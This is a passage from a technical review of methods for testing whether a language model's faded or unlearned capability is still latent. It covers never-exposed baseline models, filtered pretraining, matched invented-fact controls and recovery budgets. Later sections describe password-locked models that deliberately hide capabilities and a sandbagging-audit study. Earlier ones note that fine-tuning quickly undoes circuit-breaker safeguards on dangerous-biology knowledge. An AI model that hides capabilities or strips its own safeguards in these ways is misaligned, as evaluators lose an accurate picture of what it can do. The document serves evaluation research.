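For a large body of specialist knowledge, the floor can be very low. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining, taking out any that contained at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. They trained the filtered models on some of the remaining data again to keep the amount of training equal.

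O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance to this training. Earlier safeguards had been added to models that already had the knowledge, and according to the paper, researchers had consistently undone them within several hundred steps or fewer.

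At the other extreme, Zhou's model needed about four updates to learn one invented fact. The two experiments used different amounts of data per update, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap between them is too large for that to matter much. Each capability therefore needs its own baseline from a model that never had it, because a return after 300 steps would be strong evidence of latency for a body of specialist knowledge but no evidence for a single fact.

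O'Brien and colleagues' floor should also be useful for ordinary fading, because how fast a never-exposed model learns does not depend on how another model lost the capability. However, the floor applies only to similar models and material.

They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. Some of the unfiltered models had undergone circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of unwanted material. Fine-tuning on the unrelated text quickly undid this protection but did not change the filtered models' scores. This test distinguishes a suppressed capability from an absent one more clearly than relearning speed does, because the text could not have taught the missing facts. If a faded capability returned in the same way, while a never-exposed model gained nothing, the capability was very probably latent.

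A never-exposed model can also reveal flaws in the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on their original multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score 25%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that scored each answer without showing the others. They later trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the scores often rose. Since the documents should not have taught correct facts, they suspect the models got better at exploiting clues in the test. In a faded model, the same rise could easily be mistaken for recovery.

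#### What a filtered model still leaves uncontrolled

The quality of the filter can change the answer substantially. Rathi and Radford compared an unlearned model with models trained on data filtered in several ways. One filter removed whole medical documents, while a finer one replaced individual medical words and phrases with a placeholder. They measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than the document-filtered model, but 13 times fewer than the model trained with the finer filter.

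Savings are about 33% with the document-filtered model as the floor and about 92% with the token-filtered model. The unlearned model started out much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered ones, so its faster recovery was not due to a head start.

Neither floor is obviously correct. Before fine-tuning, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. It had therefore learned a fair amount of medicine from text the filter missed, which makes the unlearned model's advantage look too small. The token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But removing individual tokens also slightly reduced performance in biology, and the placeholders disrupted the surrounding text. These side effects may have slowed the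 model's learning of medicine during fine-tuning, beyond the effect of never having learned it before, and so made the unlearned model's advantage look too large.

Testing the models outside the filtered area helps show whether filtering had side effects. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the unfiltered model finished only 0.010 ahead on non-viral proteins, with a confidence interval that included zero, so the filter did little measurable damage there. When the researchers later trained the filtered model on the withheld data, it caught up with the unfiltered model on viral proteins. Final performance after such extensive training cannot show whether a capability was stored or newly learned.

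Zhou found that models with the same training history but different random seeds differed by more than the margin chosen in advance for treating two models as equivalent. A floor based on one retrained model could therefore be unusually high or low by chance. Ideally, researchers would train several, but few could afford to with a large model.

Retraining accounts for most of the cost. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier in their filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training. They released both filtered and unfiltered models, so others can study this area of biology without paying for the training. A developer could also save money if the capability came from a distinct later stage of training. It could return to the checkpoint before that stage, replace the relevant data with neutral data, and rerun training from there.

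### Skills that no filter can isolate

This comparison assumes that someone can identify the data that produced the capability. That is fairly easy for invented facts and feasible for specialist biology, but broad skills such as reasoning or following instructions may depend on almost all of the training data.

Data filtering can miss enough text for a model to learn some of a language. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French because a few of those documents contained short French passages. They add that training examples can contribute to a capability without containing any of the knowledge it involves. For example, a filter for medical content may miss text that makes a model better at medicine in less obvious ways.

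To produce a model that had never learned to reason, a developer might have to remove so much training text that the model became bad at learning in general. It would then be little better than a model with random weights as a floor for comparison. A narrower filter would preserve the model's general competence but leave much of its reasoning ability in place.

A filtered model may learn some things faster because of what it has missed. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. They suggest that it had learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar text, which is easier than learning what counts as medical. An unfiltered model cannot use that shortcut. If refusal were the faded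 capability, the filtered model would set the baseline too high, and the faded model might appear to have kept none of the capability.

Comparing the faded model with two filtered models can help with this uncertainty, provided that neither has such a shortcut. A model trained with a narrow filter still sees some relevant data, so it tends to recover faster than a model that never had the capability would. If the faded model recovers faster still, it has probably retained something. A broad filter can damage general competence, which tends to make recovery too slow, so a faded model that cannot beat the broadly filtered model has shown no sign of retention. If the faded model falls between the two, the comparison is inconclusive. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the unlearned model recovered faster than even the document-filtered one, so the evidence that it had kept some medical ability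 does not depend on which filter was better.

Researchers can also replace a whole stage of training if the skill improved sharply during that stage. The comparison would then show whether the stage left anything behind that helps recovery, but not whether the model stored the skill itself. If the skill developed gradually throughout pretraining, there would be no single stage to replace. For instance, it may be impossible to train a competent model without exposing it to mathematical reasoning. Researchers may then have to test something narrower that they can trace to a source in the data, such as a particular notation or proof technique.

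## Matching everything except the capability

An invented fact is about as narrow as a capability can be, and researchers who invent one control exactly where it enters the training data. They can therefore build a *matched control*, a comparison model or item that is the same as the tested one except that it never had the capability. Zhou's experiment achieves a stricter match than a data-filtered model can, because its control facts share even their names and answers with the learned ones.

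### Three histories for each fact

Zhou used 576 facts, each linking an entity to an answer, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". They cover six relations (such as element), with eight possible answers per relation and twelve entities per answer. Before any training, Zhou discarded the 12.6% of candidate facts for which Qwen2.5-1.5B already ranked the intended answer first. Zhou used 384 of the remaining 576 facts to set thresholds and the other 192 for the final test.

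Each fact then had one of three training histories:

| History | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Learned | Myrorak's element is zoridium, and its registry code is R-alpha |
| Control | Myrorak's registry code is R-alpha, and the element of another entity, Dalooq, is zoridium |
| Wrong answer | Myrorak's element is queltrium, and its registry code is R-alpha |

The control history includes the name and the answer but never links them, so if a learned fact comes back faster than its control, familiarity with the words cannot be the reason. But the control model has also had no practice at saying what Myrorak's element is, and such practice might help regardless of which answer was practiced. The third history therefore includes that practice, but with a wrong answer.

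Every model contained facts with different histories. In the main experiment, Zhou counterbalanced these histories by training models in pairs and swapping the roles, so that a fact one model had learned was a control fact in the other. If one model happened to learn everything faster, that would raise the savings for half of the facts and lower them for the other half, so the effect would cancel out. Differences in difficulty between facts also cancel out, because the comparison is always between two histories of the same fact. A second version used groups of three models, and every fact took each of the three roles once.

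This first phase lasted 500 or 750 steps. It ended at the same step for all the models in a group, and only once each had passed a set of checks, such as answering at least 90% of its learned facts correctly. All the models then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, without seeing the old ones again. After 100 steps on the new facts, Zhou made copies of each model and retrained each copy on a single fact, stated in two sentences. The test prompts used different wording from those sentences.

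The score starts from the log-odds of the right answer among the eight possible ones. Ignoring all other outputs prevents a change in answer format from counting as a change in knowledge. For fact $i$, let $\bar{g}_i$ be the average gain in log-odds over the first 16 updates of retraining. The savings for that fact, and the mean over all $N$ facts, are

$$s_i = \bar{g}_i^{\text{learned}} - \bar{g}_i^{\text{control}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

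Statisticians call this a *difference in differences*. The first subtraction, inside each $\bar{g}_i$, removes the starting level. The second removes what any fact would gain from the same retraining. Suppose the log-odds of a learned fact start at −1.0 and average 1.2 during retraining, while those of its control start at −1.4 and average 0.6. The gains are 2.2 and 2.0, so the savings are 0.2, even though the learned fact averages 0.6 higher than its control during retraining.

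### A small and early advantage

The mean score was 0.177 nats (natural-log units). The three random seeds gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and each 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Previous learning multiplied the odds after retraining by a further factor of about 1.19, so a fact that would otherwise have reached a probability of 50% would reach about 54%.

In the version with three histories, the learned facts scored 0.170 higher than the controls, though the interval excluded zero in only two of the three seeds. The wrong-answer facts scored 0.002 lower than the controls, so practice at the question gave no detectable advantage, but interference from the wrong answer could have cancelled a benefit from practice. The learned facts scored 0.171 higher than the wrong-answer facts, which Zhou treats as an upper bound because the same interference would inflate the difference.

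Zhou also converted the advantage into updates. It equaled about 0.69 of an update, or about 18% of the updates that first learning required, though the interval for one of the three seeds included zero.

Unlike $S$, a count of updates to a fixed threshold includes any head start, and the learned facts started about 0.4 nats ahead. A fact that begins at chance among eight answers has to gain about 4.1 nats to reach the 90% threshold. New facts need about four updates to get there, so they gain roughly one nat per update, and at that rate the head start alone would save about 0.4 of an update. This estimate is rough because gains are uneven across updates, but it suggests that about half of the 0.69 reflects knowledge that an ordinary test could already detect.

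The effect is therefore small, fades within 16 updates, and comes from one model that had only partly forgotten the facts. Because ordinary training on other material caused the forgetting, the result is more relevant to ordinary fading than results from unlearning are. But the model had learned the facts in at most 750 steps and began to relearn them 100 steps after switching to other material, whereas a skill from a long training run has had more time to become established and to fade.

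The choice of step 100 also mattered. When Zhou tested only a few widely spaced checkpoints, forgetting seemed greatest at step 250, where the learned facts still led by 1.1 to 1.5 nats. Closer sampling showed that the lead was lowest between steps 75 and 125, at about 0.4 nats. The lead then grew again without any practice, much like the rebound that Palit and colleagues saw.

Savings stayed between about 0.18 and 0.21 from step 50 to step 250, while the lead shrank and recovered. Over that range, apparent forgetting was a poor predictor of how much easier a fact was to relearn. Earlier in the stream, the model still knew the learned facts well, and this ceiling effect made the savings score useless. It was −4.89 at the start and −2.72 after 25 steps.

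### Adjusting for unequal starting levels

At step 100 the learned facts led by 0.38 to 0.43 nats, more than twice the savings. The size of a gain may depend on a fact's starting level. If facts that started higher gained more, $S$ could be positive even though the model had kept nothing beyond the visible lead.

Zhou made two adjustments. The first fits a straight line to the savings:

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

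Here $d_i$ is the learned fact's lead before retraining, $\beta$ is the extra savings per nat of lead, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the scatter around the line. The intercept $\alpha$ estimates the savings for a fact with no lead. It was positive in every fit and larger than the unadjusted savings in two of the three seeds.

The leads and savings in this regression came from different prompts. If they had come from the same prompts, a starting reading that was high by chance would have increased the lead and reduced the gain, creating a spurious correlation between them.

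The second adjustment fits a smooth curve of gain against starting level for each history and compares the curves at equal starting levels. This gave savings of 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248 in the three seeds, all higher than the unadjusted figures. If anything, the head start seems to have made the unadjusted savings look smaller.

Both methods may extrapolate, though. If nearly every learned fact leads its control by at least 0.2 nats, $\alpha$ depends on extending the line to a lead of zero, where there are no data. The curves have a similar weakness if few learned facts start as low as the control facts. Zhou claims only that the savings remain positive after adjusting for the behaviour that the tests measured.

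Zhou looked for a deeper trough, which would have reduced the need for adjustment. Training the models on wrong answers at a high learning rate cut the lead to about 0.09 nats but raised perplexity on the training stream to about 1,900. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token.) Both sets of facts had fallen to chance because the model had stopped working. Equal scores are a useful starting point only if both models still function, so Zhou excluded this attempt.

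### How alike two models need to be

The original plan was to avoid these adjustments by measuring savings at a checkpoint where learned and control facts were equivalent by a standard fixed in advance. Part of that standard was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Zhou set the margin at 0.03, but the distance never fell below about 0.042 in any run that left the model working.

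The two histories failed the test because the margin was too small. Models with the same history that differed only in their random seed were 0.040 apart on average, even where they were closest (confidence interval 0.039 to 0.041). Two reruns of the same experiment would have failed the test, so no amount of forgetting could have made the two histories pass it.

At their closest, models with the two histories were barely further apart than two reruns of the same history. But the distance and the lead in log-odds reached their minimums at different steps, and the lead never disappeared while the models still worked. Two models can therefore look interchangeable on a general measure of distance and still differ on a more specific measure of the capability under test.

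Researchers need to calibrate the equivalence margin before the main comparison. They can train several models with the same history but different seeds, measure the distances between them, and set the margin no lower than those distances. They also need to use the same prompts throughout, because changing only the prompt's wording within one model produced an average distance of 0.191, nearly five times the distance between seeds.

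Variation between seeds sets only a lower limit. It doesn't show how large a difference can be before it matters, which in recovery experiments depends on how much a difference in starting level would shift the recovery curve. Failing to find a difference also doesn't establish equivalence. In one seed, the interval for the wrong-answer facts against the controls ran from 0.72 of an update lost to 0.74 saved, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the main result.

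### From matched facts to matched skills

The speech recognition experiment by Plantinga and colleagues applies the same idea to a whole skill. Their control, an English-to-French model, had a training history like that of the German-to-French model, including the abrupt switch, but was never trained on German. The German-to-French model's advantage in relearning German was almost as large over this control as over a model trained only on French. This implies that training on another language first saved only about 1.7% of the steps, and that nearly all of the advantage came from the earlier training on German.

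The match is looser than with invented facts because English is itself related to German. The English-to-French model also represented German sounds better in its early layers than the French-only model did, which Plantinga and colleagues attribute to sound patterns that Germanic languages share. A control whose first language was less closely related to German might have shown less of this improvement, which would have left more of the advantage to be explained by German.

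They also kept the learning rate constant after its initial rise, although the standard recipe lowers it towards the end. With a falling rate, traces of German might have survived only because later updates had become too small to overwrite them. The constant rate made the models slightly worse at transcription. Most language models train with a falling rate, so an early capability may leave stronger traces in them than it did here.

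Differences in general learning ability cancel out with counterbalanced facts, but not in comparisons between whole models. Long training might have made the faded model slower or faster at learning in general, which would change how quickly it recovers the capability.

### Models that become worse at learning

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to learn new things. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested how it changes over long training. They trained transformers of 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens per language, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on five billion tokens of Vietnamese, and discarded it. The original model therefore never trained on Vietnamese,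 which is not closely related to any of the eight languages.

They measured the area under the curve of prediction error during the Vietnamese training, where a smaller area means faster learning. If $A_k$ is the area after cycle $k$, the percentage change since the first cycle is

$$100 \times \left(\frac{A_k}{A_1} - 1\right).$$

All the models eventually got worse. The two smallest declined right after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The largest first improved by more than 1.5%, presumably because other languages helped it with Vietnamese, before declining. Three small models trained on a steady mixture of the eight languages also got worse, so the decline does not require sudden changes of data.

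The point at which decline began followed a power law:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.8269}$$

where $T$ is the number of five-billion-token blocks and $P$ the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, this predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion, after about 9 trillion. Both predictions reach far beyond the sizes tested. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also chose their learning rates at the outset, from training on English, so some of the decline might disappear if each checkpoint had its own best rate.

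The prediction for a billion parameters fits earlier evidence from Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was up to 3% worse at following instructions. On other tests, such as reasoning and question answering, it dropped to the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. They did not see this in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

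The decline also depended on the new task. When Springer and colleagues trained the same OLMo-1B checkpoints to handle images, longer pretraining kept improving performance on that task, even as some older abilities declined more.

### Models that become better at learning

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same kind of instruction data that Springer and colleagues had used, and the checkpoints with more pretraining predicted new examples from that dataset better. The benefit leveled off or slightly reversed only on a different set of instructions.

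Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, propose that both results can be explained by *sharpness*, or how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. In simple gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so lowering the rate late in pretraining raises that limit. In two models whose developers had kept the rate constant and then lowered it, estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply as it fell. A sharper model changes more with each update, so it learns new things and forgets old ones faster. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking sharpness to the falling rate is mostly correlational.

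If the same update changes a model more once its training learning rate has fallen, recovery tests that compare the end of a training run with an earlier checkpoint have a problem. The faded model will often be the final one, while an older checkpoint used as a floor comes from when the rate was still high. Even if both are retrained at the same learning rate, the final model could recover faster just because each update changes it more, or it could overshoot and seem to recover worse.

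Equal performance before recovery also isn't enough to show that a capability is latent. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, a weight decay of 0.5 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. They conclude that models with similar pretraining loss may differ in plasticity, meaning how well they adapt to fine-tuning.

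In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with the learning rate. After pretraining, their 8-billion-parameter model with a constant rate scored 0.8 points below the best model with a falling rate, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points above the best such model. With 1 billion parameters, the advantage after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points. They searched for the best fine-tuning rate separately for each model, so one badly chosen rate cannot explain the difference. A never-exposed model should therefore share the faded model's pretraining settings as well as its data and size.

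### Teaching both models something unrelated

Since long training can push learning ability in either direction, researchers should measure it in the models they are comparing. They can teach both models a task that is new to both and doesn't draw on the faded capability. Let $T$ be the number of updates a model needs to reach a fixed score. A simple correction, offered here as an illustration, is

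$$R_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{T_{\text{faded}}^{\text{old}} \,/\, T_{\text{control}}^{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{faded}}^{\text{new}} \,/\, T_{\text{control}}^{\text{new}}}$$

where "old" refers to the faded capability and "new" to the unrelated task. Suppose the faded model recovers in 60 updates and a never-exposed model learns the same thing in 100, for apparent savings of 40%. If the faded model also learns the unrelated task in 75 updates against 100, the corrected ratio is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8, and the savings fall to 20%. If it needs 120 updates for the unrelated task, the ratio is 0.5 and the savings rise to 50%.

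The correction assumes that a change in learning ability affects both tasks in the same proportion. The OLMo-1B results show that this assumption can fail, since one kind of fine-tuning got worse and another did not. Using several unrelated tasks is safer than using one, and they should resemble the recovery task in format, difficulty and amount of data. If the tasks give different corrections, the range of corrected values shows the uncertainty better than the average does.

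Finding tasks that are truly unrelated is hard. In the experiment by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, how well a model learned Vietnamese depended on the language it had just studied. English helped most and Japanese least, and these differences often hid the loss of plasticity. To locate the start of the decline, they therefore compared only checkpoints that followed Chinese, German or Russian, which helped with Vietnamese to a similar degree. A model with a faded capability has usually just trained for a long time on other material. If the "unrelated" task resembles that material, the model would look like a fast learner, and correcting for its speed would hide real savings.

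Judging plasticity from a model's internals would avoid the need for extra training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tried several internal measures, including the average size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units, and whether attention patterns had become too diffuse or too narrow. None tracked the decline in plasticity reliably across models. In the 12-million-parameter model, for example, learning kept getting worse after the fifth cycle, but the share of inactive units did not rise.

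### Optimisers, learning rates and seeds

Recovery training can also treat the two models differently. AdamW, the optimiser in most of these experiments, keeps running averages of recent gradients (which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error) and of their squares. It sets each step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. If the faded model keeps these averages from its earlier training and the control starts with empty ones, their first updates will differ for reasons unrelated to whether the capability is still stored. Zhou started a new optimiser for every fact and history. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset theirs before each task, so they could attribute the decline to the weights.

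With a new optimiser and no warm-up, AdamW's first update changes almost every weight by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. The first step is therefore similar in size across models, though it will still affect a sharper model more strongly.

The evidence on sharpness is another reason to tune the learning rate separately for each model. In experiments with 30-million-parameter models, Springer and colleagues found that at a fixed, fairly high rate, longer pretraining often made models worse at the new task. When they tuned the rate for each checkpoint, the decline disappeared on some tasks but not others. The faded model and the control should therefore get the same search over the same range of rates. Searching ten rates for the faded model and one for the control would favour the faded model even if the two were identical. Ideally, researchers would choose the rate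 using items that aren't in the final comparison, and publish the results at every rate.

The transition into recovery training may also matter. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared an abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual one, and with a constant mixture that included some pretraining text. Both alternatives to the abrupt switch reduced the harm from long pretraining while keeping strong performance on the new task. If a faded model does badly after an abrupt switch, then, the switch itself may be the cause. Mixing in pretraining text could also compromise a recovery test, because that text could contain examples of the capability being tested.

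Repeated runs differ even with identical settings. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) fine-tuned language models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps and introduced small disturbances during fine-tuning. Longer pretraining could make the final weights more sensitive to these disturbances, and the same happened when OLMo checkpoints were trained on mathematics problems. Runs that end with different weights may still recover a capability at the same speed, but a late checkpoint may need more repeated runs than an early one for an equally reliable estimate of that speed.

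Repeating only the recovery run misses the variation that comes from the seed of the training that produced the model. Zhou computed confidence intervals by resampling the 192 test facts within models that were already trained, and three training seeds are too few to estimate how much the savings would vary across new seeds. Testing more facts would narrow each interval but wouldn't improve that estimate. Plantinga and colleagues instead based their intervals on differences between seeds, with at least three models for each language pair.

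## How many examples recovery may use

The *example budget* is the largest number of training examples that recovery may use and still count as evidence that the capability was latent. No single budget, such as 100 examples, works for every capability, because the number of examples is a poor measure of how much training a model has had. Even models that certainly have a capability vary widely in how many examples they need before they show it.

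### Examples, updates, tokens and compute

Suppose recovery training uses $n$ distinct examples with an average length of $L$ tokens, and goes through them $E$ times in batches of $B$. Then

$$\text{updates} = \frac{nE}{B}, \qquad \text{tokens} = nEL, \qquad \text{compute} \approx 6PnEL$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and the last formula is a common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations. A rule such as "under 100 examples" limits $n$ and leaves everything else open.

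The number of passes through the training data can matter more than the number of examples. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on problems with long worked solutions, using 51,200 updates in each run. One pass through 51,200 examples gave an average score of 17% on three mathematics and science tests, while 32 passes through 1,600 examples gave 39%. They chose the learning rate to suit the single pass, so the settings did not favour repetition. Part of the gain came from learning to finish an answer. The model finished only 24% of its answers after the single pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes.

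Examples also differ in length. Those solutions ran to as many as 10,000 tokens, whereas Zhou's model relearned a fact from two sentences. Counting updates doesn't solve this problem, because an update can use a lot of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a model of 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, that regained its original level on biology text 50 updates after unlearning. Each update used about 260,000 tokens of biology, or 13 million in all, and the original model's whole training had included only about 137 million. The 50 updates are informative because models trained without the biology articles needed 325 to 350.

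The quality of an example is hard to judge by looking at it. Kopiczko and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B did about as well when trained on solutions that ended in a wrong answer as when trained on correct ones, and sometimes better. They suggest that the wrong solutions came from harder problems, which may teach more. The format matters too. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that unlearned models tended to need fewer examples when the recovery data had the same format as the unlearning data.

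The same examples can also have very different effects under different training settings. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), one pass through the recovery data had a negligible effect at a learning rate of 0.000005, but more than a negligible effect at 0.00001 and above. With plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, no model recovered anything, and the model that had never seen the data learned nothing either.

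O'Brien and colleagues say that fine-tuning set-ups are difficult to compare, so they compare theirs with earlier ones by the number of distinct examples, the number of updates, and the number of updates multiplied by batch size.

Unlearning researchers often choose a recovery budget by convention. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents, five passes, batches of four and at most 500 updates. If each document is one training example, that makes about 63 updates, so the cap never applies. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 40 examples and 64 updates, also in batches of four. A conventional budget is good enough for ranking unlearning methods, and *TRIAGE* claims no more than that. But someone with a single faded model needs to know what recovery within 50 examples means in absolute terms.

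### Capabilities hidden behind a password

One way to find out how many examples recovery takes is to try it on models that certainly have the capability. Fabien Roger proposed such models in a 2023 post, *Password-locked models*. Greenblatt and colleagues, including Roger, then tested them at length.

They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker one otherwise. The default password was an innocuous sentence placed at the start and end of the prompt. Most prompts without this password contained a wrong one, so the model had to learn the right password rather than react to any odd sentence.

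| Task | Model with the hidden capability | Weak model it imitates without the password | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions |
| Competition mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 solutions |
| Explaining a bug in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 explanations |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

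Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on demonstrations without the password and tested them on separate problems. They used the score with the password as the ceiling.

On the three tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, while MMLU needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The MMLU runs also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may explain some of the difference.

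On the bug explanations, the score rose quickly but levelled off well below the ceiling. The strong model for this task had been trained with reinforcement learning, and its explanations were better than the reference explanations used as demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues nearly closed the gap by using the strong model's own answers as demonstrations instead.

"A single demonstration" also makes the training sound shorter than it was. The model went through that one example 256, 512 or 1,024 times, and Greenblatt and colleagues reported whichever number gave the best average test score. With more demonstrations they reduced the passes in proportion, so up to 256 demonstrations the total stayed in the same range. Counted this way, their smallest run was no smaller than the conventional unlearning tests:

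| Experiment | Distinct examples | Passes | Examples × passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt and colleagues, one demonstration | 1 | 256–1,024 | 256–1,024 |
| *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* | 40 | 6.4 | 256 |
| *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Kopiczko and colleagues, a run with heavy repetition | 400 | 128 | 51,200 |

Choosing the number of passes by test score does little harm when the model is known to have the capability. In a test for latency, it would favour the faded model unless the control's number of passes were chosen the same way.

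#### Weak demonstrations and other kinds of problem

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own hidden ability, however many demonstrations they were given. The wrong solutions found to teach as well as right ones came instead from a fairly capable model, on problems it happened to get wrong.

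Recovery spread well beyond the problems in the demonstrations. After 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, such as algebra, performance in the other areas recovered as fully as if the demonstrations had covered every area. In a model locked on both code and mathematics, training on one also restored the other. On MMLU, the amount of spread varied by subject. Most of this spread remained even when each subject had its own password.

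Recovery was also possible without demonstrations. In one method, the model attempted problems, a grader marked 640 answers per round, and the model trained on the best 64. Over 50 rounds, this restored most of the performance on code and bug explanations, provided the weak answers were good enough to start from. A count of demonstrations would leave out the 32,000 graded answers this method used.

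#### Models that hid the capability from the start

All these models had first learned the capability openly and then learned to hide it. To see whether this made recovery unusually easy, Greenblatt and colleagues trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Without the password, half of the 32 functions left the numbers unchanged. Some models learned all the functions first and the password rule later. Others learned under the password rule from the first training step, and needed two to four times as much data to recover to the same level. More training on the password rule also made recovery slower in the models that learned it later.

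So the number of examples needed depends on both the capability and how it came to be hidden. Ordinary fading probably requires more examples than these experiments did, because a password-locked model is trained on its hidden capability until the end of its training, while a faded model may not have been trained on it for a long time. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they trained the strong behaviour in deliberately, which may make it easier to bring out, and they expect their results to be less informative about capabilities that nobody meant to hide.

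A limit of 100 examples would have missed much of the hidden performance on MMLU. The obvious remedy is to raise the limit to about 500.

### When a few examples are enough to teach

A model can learn a good deal from 500 examples, or from far fewer, which is a problem for a limit of 500. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so it could not have known anything about them. Its accuracy on other questions from the same set still improved significantly. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to accidental patterns in the questions, which let the model do better without knowing the answers.

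They also cite an earlier result in which an unlearned model scored 29.9% on dangerous biology. Training on five examples from data it was supposed to keep raised the score to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. This recovery is strong evidence of latency, because so little unrelated text is unlikely to have taught the model that much biology. A similar rise after 100 examples would be poor evidence in the case of the invented authors.

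Even one example may be too many. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained a set of models, some of them password-locked, and another team tried to work out which ones were locked. Training on a single correct demonstration brought out the hidden performance of every locked model, but it also raised the scores of two ordinary models by about 10 percentage points on some tests. It took most models to nearly 100% at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win every game by copying the moves in the demonstration.

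Fine-tuning raised one locked model's score on a computer security test by about 36 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Much of the gain therefore did not come from the capability that the model's makers had hidden. Roger's original post had warned that fine-tuning can teach new skills, so using it may lead to an overestimate of what a model could already do.

The number of examples and the shape of the accuracy curve are therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases, as Donoway and colleagues also point out. Feng and colleagues recommend stating an "injection budget" for every test, a limit on how much new information the procedure may put into the model. Measuring that information in bits is a separate problem, but setting a budget in examples requires only a suitable comparison model.

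### Setting the budget with a never-exposed model

Recovery should be limited to the largest number of examples that produces no detectable learning in a competent model that never had the capability. If the faded model improves within that limit, the examples alone are unlikely to explain the improvement.

Let $F(n)$ be the average score of the never-exposed model after recovery training on $n$ examples, and let $\delta$ be the largest rise that could plausibly come from differences between random seeds. The budget is then

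$$n^* = \max\{\,n : F(m) - F(0) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } m \le n\,\}.$$

Researchers would first fix the source and length of the examples, the number of passes, the batch size, the optimiser, the learning rate and the test. They would then train the never-exposed model on 1, 2, 4, 8 and more examples, several times each. Every repetition should use a new seed and a new draw of examples, because results from so few examples depend heavily on which ones are drawn. Each number of examples needs separate runs, since testing one long run at intervals would confound the number of examples with the number of updates.

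The researchers would then write down the limit, $n^*$, before giving the faded model any recovery training. Otherwise, they could look at its recovery curve and set the limit just beyond the point where the capability came back.

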